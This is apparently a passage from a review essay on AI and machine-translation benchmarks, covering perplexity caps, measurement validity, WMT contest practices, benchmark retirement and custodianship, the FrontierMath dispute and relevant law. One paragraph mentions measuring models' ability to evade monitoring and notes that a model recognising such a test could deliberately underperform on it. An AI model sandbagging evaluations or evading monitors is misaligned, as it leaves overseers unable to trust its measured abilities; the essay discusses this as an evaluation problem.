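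Perplexity avoids several faults of safety benchmarks. It needs no judge and no definition of harm, and it can keep falling long after a model answers every question on an ordinary test correctly. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI measures loss on unpublished internal code that it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began resolving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

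Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't register what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists these examples, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

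| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below two of the others. The index is Anthropic's, but OpenAI's figures suggest the same weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit on loss would barely have affected OpenAI while it developed its reasoning models. It would matter more now, because loss has been falling quickly again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

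In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap could slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 percent as fast as capability at the leading edge, with a margin of error from 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the largest companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result transfers easily, because companies under a cap would put much more effort into everything it didn't cover.

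Kaplan makes the same objection about incentives. A cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The remaining drawback is that developers can shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. Under a cap, a company would benefit from making its model look worse at prediction than it could be, whereas people in a contest exploit a metric to make a system look better than it is. The evidence from translation is therefore little help in catching companies that understate their models' ability.

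The companies' figures aren't comparable yet either, because each company measures loss on its own code. Only the slopes of the two curves can be compared, and Mowshowitz adds that models also divide text into tokens differently. SacreBLEU solved a similar problem in translation. Publishing a common text would solve part of the problem here, but companies could then train on it. Keeping the text private would prevent this, but outsiders couldn't check the result. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions.

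Anthropic would rather combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This covers more of what matters, but it brings back the problem of combining scores, and a model that recognised a test of evasion could deliberately do badly on it. Pretraining loss is probably harder for a model to manipulate, since developers measure it before the later training that teaches the model to pursue goals. But OpenAI's plan would still need some safety measurement, because before crossing a limit, a company would have to show that it could understand and monitor its models well enough, and perplexity can't measure that.

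## How to run a shared benchmark so that its faults are found

A third group of researchers accepts that shared tests are useful and that they go wrong. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like a school exam or an intelligence test. On this view, every claim based on a score needs its own evidence, which can go out of date.

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) borrows a framework from social scientists, who have long had to measure things nobody can observe directly, such as democracy. It separates four levels: the loose idea people start with, an exact definition of it, the instrument that applies the definition, and the measurements themselves. If two privacy benchmarks rank models differently, their designers may have defined a privacy violation differently, which is a dispute that lawyers and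 patients can help with. Or the designers may agree on the definition, but one of them may have chosen a poor judge model, which is a technical problem.

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the principle as

$$M(F)\wedge A\rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $I$ is the conclusion, and $A$ is the set of assumptions needed to get from one to the other. They recommend stating the conclusion, listing the assumptions, gathering evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. The hospital might want to conclude that System A will find three-quarters of urgent messages next winter. That assumes that winter messages resemble the old ones and that the nurses' labels are right. If a second nurse confirms the labels but System A does worse on messages about flu, the hospital should limit its claim to other subjects.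 Salaudeen and colleagues make a similar case in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), starting from the claim somebody wants to make and working back to the evidence it requires.

Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and every model did poorly. Some researchers asked whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that to conclude this, researchers must rule out other explanations for the low scores, such as too few families in the data or missing information about them.

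Benchmark designers often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between a test's tasks and the quality it is meant to measure can misdirect research and policy, and supplies a checklist for designers. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 34 percent come with an explicit statement of which risks they cover and which they leave out.

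A checklist takes little effort, but people can fill it in carelessly, and a designer fills it in only once. BLEU would have passed a reasonable check in 2002, when its scores matched human judgement on the systems of the day. Its users needed rules for finding out when that stopped being true. WMT, the yearly translation contest, has tried more of these rules than almost any other benchmark.

### New test items every year

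Fresh items are the main defence against test-set overfitting and contamination. For the 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues collected news articles from February, social media threads from March and April, and a story published in April. Professional agencies then translated them. Teams received the source texts in June and had two weeks to return their translations, so they had little chance to train on the answers. The organisers also used a model to predict how hard each text was to translate, and kept the hardest news, speech and social media texts.

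This costs money every year, since each domain needs about 9,000 words of source text and a new professional translation into every target language. It also means that scores from different years can't be compared directly. Nor does it fix a faulty metric, which will give wrong scores to new texts in the same way as old ones.

Hidden items are a cheaper alternative because organisers can reuse them, but they are hard to keep hidden. WMT's organisers collect translations from commercial models by sending the texts to the companies' servers. A safety tester who does the same with secret prompts reveals them to the developer, and must rely on the developer's promise not to keep or study them unless the test runs on machines that the developer cannot inspect.

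Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty items. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes keeping the items private but publishing everything else, including the method, the evaluators' qualifications and the results of contamination checks. It models a benchmark's validity $B$ from one period to the next as

$$B_{t+1}=(1-\delta)B_t+A,$$

where $\delta$ is the share of validity lost and $A$ is the amount that new work restores. Losses grow as models improve and as developers learn about the items. Renewal depends on money, expert labour and the accountability of whoever runs the test. If both numbers stay constant, validity settles at $A/\delta$. With invented figures, a public test that loses 30 percent a year and regains 0.15 settles at 0.5. A protected test that loses only 10 percent needs just 0.05 a year to stay at the same level. The model has no data behind it, and nobody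 knows how to put a single number on validity, but it does show why secrecy and renewal can partly substitute for each other.

### Telling developers less about their scores

Every score that a developer sees reveals a little about the test items. WMT limits this by hiding teams' names on the leaderboard while the contest is open and making each team pick one main entry. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, from 2015, works on the scores themselves. It announces a new result only if a system beats the previous best by more than a fixed step. If $\eta$ is the step, $\hat R(f_t)$ the measured error of submission $t$, and $R_t$ the announced error, then

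$$R_t=\begin{cases}\hat R(f_t)\text{ rounded to the nearest multiple of }\eta & \text{if }\hat R(f_t)<R_{t-1}-\eta,\\ R_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here is a short run with a step of one percentage point:

| Submission | Measured error (%) | Error needed for a new result | Announced error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.6 | any | 13 |
| 2 | 12.3 | below 12 | 13 |
| 3 | 11.8 | below 12 | 12 |
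| 4 | 11.2 | below 11 | 12 |
| 5 | 10.7 | below 11 | 11 |

The second submission scores slightly higher than the first, but the developer does not find out and so cannot build on a gain that may have been luck.

The Ladder also stops the contestant who, under ordinary scoring, could get about 60 percent of the answers right on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions by combining 1,000 files of coin flips. Suppose the Ladder reports an error of 50 percent for the first file. A later file then gets a new score only if its error is below 49 percent, which happens about once in 44 tries. After that, a file needs an error below 48 percent, which happens about once in 30,000. The contestant therefore usually learns something useful about only one file, and gains nothing by combining the rest at random.

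Blum and Hardt proved that even an attacker can push the best announced score only about $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ away from the truth, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of items. Leaving out constants, this is about 0.12 for 1,000 submissions and 10,000 items, compared with 0.32 under the worst-case formula for ordinary scoring. With a million submissions, the first figure rises only to 0.13. But the proof requires a step of about the same size, and few researchers would accept a leaderboard that ignored gains of less than 12 points. A one-point step is more practical but has no such guarantee.

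Even with a one-point step, the Ladder hides the small improvements that Liberman thinks drive most progress. The 120 Kaggle contests that Roelofs's team studied suggest that a large hidden test set and a limit on submissions are usually enough without it. The Ladder is most useful where the prize is large and submissions are unlimited, but it doesn't help once the test items have leaked.

### Metrics that fail in different ways

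Scoring with several metrics can expose a system that was trained to do well on only one of them. WMT's automatic ranking for 2025 usually combined five scores, two from metrics that use a human reference and three from metrics that do not. Metrics that use a reference usually agree better with human judgments when the reference is good, but the others are unaffected by mistakes in a bad reference.

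Organisers can look for faults where metrics disagree. Kocmi and colleagues used each of the five metrics to sort the systems' translations of a paragraph into tenths, from worst to best. In 24 percent of cases, the metrics placed the same translation at least six tenths apart. The organisers looked for a simple cause, such as a system copying the source text, and found no consistent pattern. An average would have hidden these disagreements, so organisers should also publish each metric's score.

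Agreement between metrics is less informative than disagreement, because metrics can share a fault, as they probably did when Shy-hunyuan-MT won the automatic ranking. Command A, one of the language models used to grade translations, was also the basis of a contest entry. An extra metric is easy to run, but its value depends on how much it differs from the others. A metric that matches characters is a crude measure of translation quality, but it is useful alongside four neural networks trained on similar ratings.

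### People who can overrule the scores

The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* told teams in advance that the human ranking would "supersede" the automatic one. In Egyptian Arabic, this rule kept a nearly useless system from winning.

For most language pairs, the judges marked each error as minor or major and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. To save money, the organisers showed them only the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most. English to Japanese still took 7,182 judgements at an average of 89 seconds each, or about 178 hours of work for 19 sets of translations. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) points out that this work has to be repeated to compare a new system with older ones. People must judge all the systems again, because scores from separate rounds of judging are not on the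 same scale.

Human judges also make mistakes. WMT gave all the judges for each language pair one shared set of passages. The average correlation between judges ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.17 for Maasai, and two language pairs had only one judge each, so nobody could measure agreement there. A translation researcher who checked the Serbian results found that judges had missed nonexistent words and marked correct passages as errors. Serbian has two alphabets, and judges sometimes marked every word wrong because a system used Latin when the task called for Cyrillic. Their scores for such passages ranged from 10 to 90.

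The researcher then judged 40 documents again for nine of the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at the top, but Claude and an online service, which had also ranked among the best, did about as well as a system that the official judges had placed much lower. One person's judgement of 40 documents cannot overturn the official ranking, but it does show that a benchmark should test its judges as well as its metrics, by having several people judge some of the same passages and checking a sample independently.

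Automatic scores can reduce the amount of human work without replacing it. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimate the true gap between two systems from a few passages that people have judged and many that they have not. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta=\bar F_{\text{unjudged}}+\left(\bar Y_{\text{judged}}-\bar F_{\text{judged}}\right),$$

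where $\bar F$ is the average gap according to the metric and $\bar Y$ the average gap according to people. Suppose a metric puts System A ahead of System B by 4 points on 10,000 unjudged passages. On 200 judged passages, the metric puts A ahead by 5 points and people put it ahead by 3. The metric has exaggerated A's lead by 2 points, so the corrected estimate is 4 − 2, or 2 points.

With many unjudged passages and a suitable weight on the metric's scores, the share of human work saved is roughly the square of the correlation between the metric's score gaps and the human score gaps on individual passages. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the work, and one of about 0.7 saves half. Even a metric whose gaps tend to run opposite to the human ones can help, because a consistent error is easy to correct. But the correction assumes that the judged passages are a random sample. WMT picks passages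 on which systems differ, so a correction based on its judgements would apply to difficult passages of that kind, and perhaps not to ordinary text.

Zouhar and colleagues try to collect human knowledge once and reuse it in later evaluations. Contributors to the Last Translation Benchmark submit passages that leading systems translate badly, each with a correct translation and one or more written rules for checking new attempts. In one English sentence, two new nurses share the men's 100-metre world record. Leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, and a general-purpose judge might miss the mistake for the same reason the systems made it. The rule for this passage is to check the word's gender, so a model can grade a translation even if it could not have translated the sentence correctly itself. The final score is the share of passages whose translations satisfy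 all their rules.

The first version has 3,456 passages in 109 languages, and another contributor reviewed each one. Zouhar and colleagues say it is meant to find weaknesses, so a score of 40 percent would not mean that a system gets most ordinary sentences wrong. A translation can also satisfy every rule and still be poor in other ways. Because contributors looked for passages that defeated particular systems, those systems may score worse than equally good ones that nobody tried to defeat.

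### A yearly test of the metrics

WMT also runs a contest for metrics, in which the organisers compare each metric's output with the human judgements from the translation contest. According to WMT, the 2026 contest tested how well metrics could find the errors in a translation, predict its human score and identify passages with no errors. OpenUnlearning likewise tests unlearning metrics on models with a known history.

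In one part of the contest, participants called Breakers attack the metrics by writing examples that they expect the metrics to misjudge. Metric developers score those examples along with the ordinary test data, and the Breakers then receive the scores and can publish an analysis. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026) lists attacks based on gender bias and on translations that omit or add content. Unlike the ordinary data, these examples can expose a fault in a metric that no current translation system has exploited.

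The supply of human judgements limits how good the contest can be. The organisers dropped English to Korean in July 2026 because they could not obtain any judgements for it. A metric's good result applies only to the kinds of systems that entered that year, so the organisers have to repeat the contest.

For a long time, this work had little effect on other researchers. Throughout the 2010s, WMT had human rankings and yearly evidence of BLEU's weaknesses, yet most translation papers still relied on BLEU alone. WMT controls its own ranking, but conference reviewers decide which other papers to accept. Those reviewers did not have to follow WMT's annual findings, and authors who did were not rewarded for it.

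The contest can also help create the next standard. WMT (2025) recommended that teams use COMET during development because it had "high correlation with humans". The correlation held for earlier systems, but the recommendation encouraged developers to optimise for a family of metrics that the organisers were about to use in their automatic ranking. It would have been safer to recommend one metric for development and keep an unrelated one for evaluation.

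The organisers have since changed how they release automatic rankings, which they control. In 2025 they released them in August, about three months before the human results. For 2026, WMT said it would publish no preliminary automatic ranking, so no team could advertise a win that human evaluation later reversed. Conferences would need to set similar rules to change ordinary papers, such as requiring a second metric of a different kind for any claimed improvement. Nobody has tested such a rule properly. A conference could test one by applying it in some subject areas a year before others, then having people judge a sample of the improvements claimed in each.

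### A date or a trigger for retirement

Old tests rarely disappear by themselves. MNIST, a test of recognising handwritten digits, still has a public leaderboard, although current methods get about 99.87 percent right and Freiesleben and Zezulka describe it as essentially solved. With so few errors left, small differences in score may reflect chance or mislabelled digits.

WMT avoids the problem by using each test set for one contest and then releasing it for development. Benchmarks without a yearly cycle need a rule for when to replace their test sets. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting on evaluations, asks designers to state in advance what would make them reconsider a test, such as scores near the maximum, contamination or changes in the models. It also asks who will maintain the test and how users can report errors. The hospital might decide to replace its 200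 messages when the best system finds 19 of the 20 urgent ones, or after two years, whichever comes first.

*DeepFact* (2026) describes rules for a benchmark whose answers change when auditors, including AI agents, show that an old verdict was wrong. The maintainers keep a small hidden set of items with reliable answers and watch whether accuracy on it falls. People check the benchmark again once agents have changed about 5 percent of the verdicts. Revision stops when the money runs out, when accuracy on the hidden set levels off above a target, or at a date chosen in advance. Anyone who publishes a score must state which version of the benchmark they used.

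Replacing a test means new scores can't be compared with old ones, which is why authors kept using BLEU and ImageNet's old labels. DeepFact's solution is to save the systems' outputs and score them again under the new version. This works if only the answer key or the metric has changed. If the questions are new, maintainers need to run the old systems again and should do so while those systems are still available.

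The people who have to apply a retirement rule may not want to. Designers gain citations as long as others use their test, and a company with the top score has little reason to say the test is no longer useful. There is also little direct evidence that written rules help. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because of its own audit of the tasks, and no rule required it to. The best argument for a rule is that without one, a critic has to persuade thousands of people that it is time to retire the test.

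### Who holds the test

All of this takes staff and money for years. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 safety benchmarks, classes 137 of their code repositories as stale. A finished benchmark may not need new code, but if somebody reports a mistake in one of these, there may be nobody to correct it. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, has more than 2,600 citations, although it never went through peer review.

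Four kinds of custodian could maintain a common safety test:

| Custodian | Who usually pays | Who sees hidden items | Who may change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | member companies and sponsors | its staff and contractors | its working groups |
| Government institute | taxpayers | its staff | the institute, within its government's policy |
| Academic maintainers | grants, sometimes companies | the maintainers, or everyone | the maintainers |
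| AI developer | the developer | its own staff | the developer |

*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) discusses what should follow Perspective, a free Google service that many researchers used to measure toxic language. If one company owns an instrument, it can end everyone's access, so the paper recommends that several institutions share the cost. Then the withdrawal of one would slow maintenance without stopping it. The paper recommends MLCommons, a non-profit industry association that already ran common speed tests for AI hardware, as a model. Its working group includes companies, academics and civil society, and its safety benchmark, AILuminate, has numbered versions. AILuminate covers 12 kinds of hazard, keeps a set of prompts hidden and grades systems from Poor to Excellent. Several institutions share the cost of MLCommons, but some of its members develop the models that it grades, so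 they have a common interest in a test that most of them pass.

Government institutes do not sell models, and NIST judged speech-technology contests for decades without entering them. Institutes can also hold test material that is too dangerous to publish, such as questions about weapons. But much of their access to unreleased models depends on voluntary agreements, and companies could become less willing to cooperate with an institute that published harsh results. A new government can also change an institute's priorities.

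Academics are freer to criticise, but their funding seldom lasts. *Bye Bye Perspective API* notes that grants run out well before a measuring tool stops needing maintenance, and calls on three scholarly associations to set up a permanent working group with its own funding. Developers have the most money and the best access to their models, and OpenAI's audits of programming tests show that they can do this work well, but they also have the strongest reason to stop looking for faults once the scores are good.

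WMT has lasted for two decades by mixing these arrangements. Its organisers come from universities and companies, and its sponsors in 2026 included Google, Microsoft, Tencent and Cohere, some of which also compete. Tom Kocmi of Cohere leads the organisers and is the first author of Cohere's 2026 entry. In 2025, Cohere employees judged the Italian translations, but they did not obviously favour their employer, since its contest entry finished between fifth and seventh. WMT protects itself mainly by publishing the submissions, the source texts and every human judgement, so that outsiders can check them. A safety benchmark with hidden prompts cannot publish as much, so it needs stricter separation between the people who run it and the people it grades.

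### The dispute over FrontierMath

The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath became the subject of a dispute because its funding was disclosed late. The research group Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, with hundreds of difficult, unpublished problems written by mathematicians. The best models solved about 2 percent of them. In December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25 percent. Epoch AI disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

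Some of the mathematicians had not known this when they wrote their problems. Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu said in January 2025 that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and acknowledged that this had been a mistake. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see.

No evidence emerged that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But a company can benefit from a test in other ways, such as using it to choose among versions of a model, and rivals did not have that option. The public release of o3 scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version, more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems, any of which could explain the gap. But the secrecy had already inclined many people to suspect something worse.

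OpenAI's money paid for a hard test that might not otherwise have existed, so a ban on company funding could do more harm than good. It would have been enough to state, before anyone reported a score, who had paid, who could see which problems, and what those with access had agreed not to do with them. A written agreement and a hidden set of problems ready from the start would have made those promises easier to check.

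### What the law asks for

Laws could make a safety test standard much faster than habit or peer review, but so far they mostly haven't named one. The EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks in several places. Eriksson and colleagues list its provisions on the accuracy and security of high-risk systems and on deciding which general-purpose models pose a *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Developers of those models must evaluate them with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. The final code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. It lists benchmarks as one example of a suitable method, alongside adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people do harm, but doesn't require any particular benchmark. It also calls for qualified evaluators, enough time and computing power, and in many cases outside testers.

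California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarise the results of these assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published safety frameworks, but neither law specifies which tests companies must run.

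The closest thing to a fixed test in these laws is the AI Act's presumption that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The Act lets the European Commission change this threshold and add benchmarks without a new law, because its drafters expected the threshold to become outdated.

Because of this flexibility, two companies can both comply with the law and publish results that nobody can compare. That is a serious drawback when, as Desai and colleagues found, safety benchmarks often disagree. A required test would solve that problem, but it would be hard to remove, as European car regulation shows. From the 1990s until 2017, European law required carmakers to measure fuel consumption with a specific laboratory driving cycle. The International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that cars on the road emitted about 9 percent more carbon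 dioxide than their official figures in 2001 and about 40 percent more by 2015. Critics had known about the growing gap for years, but taxes and emission targets depended on the old figures, so regulators had to negotiate both a new test and a way to convert between the old and new figures.

A law could get most of the comparability with less of this risk by naming a custodian instead of a test. Companies would have to report results on the custodian's current version, which the custodian would have to replace by a set date. During the changeover, companies would run both versions on the same models so that regulators could see how much of any change in scores came from the test. Because the custodian would have a great deal of power over companies with strong reasons to influence it, the law would need to specify the custodian's funding, access rules and procedure for changing the test.
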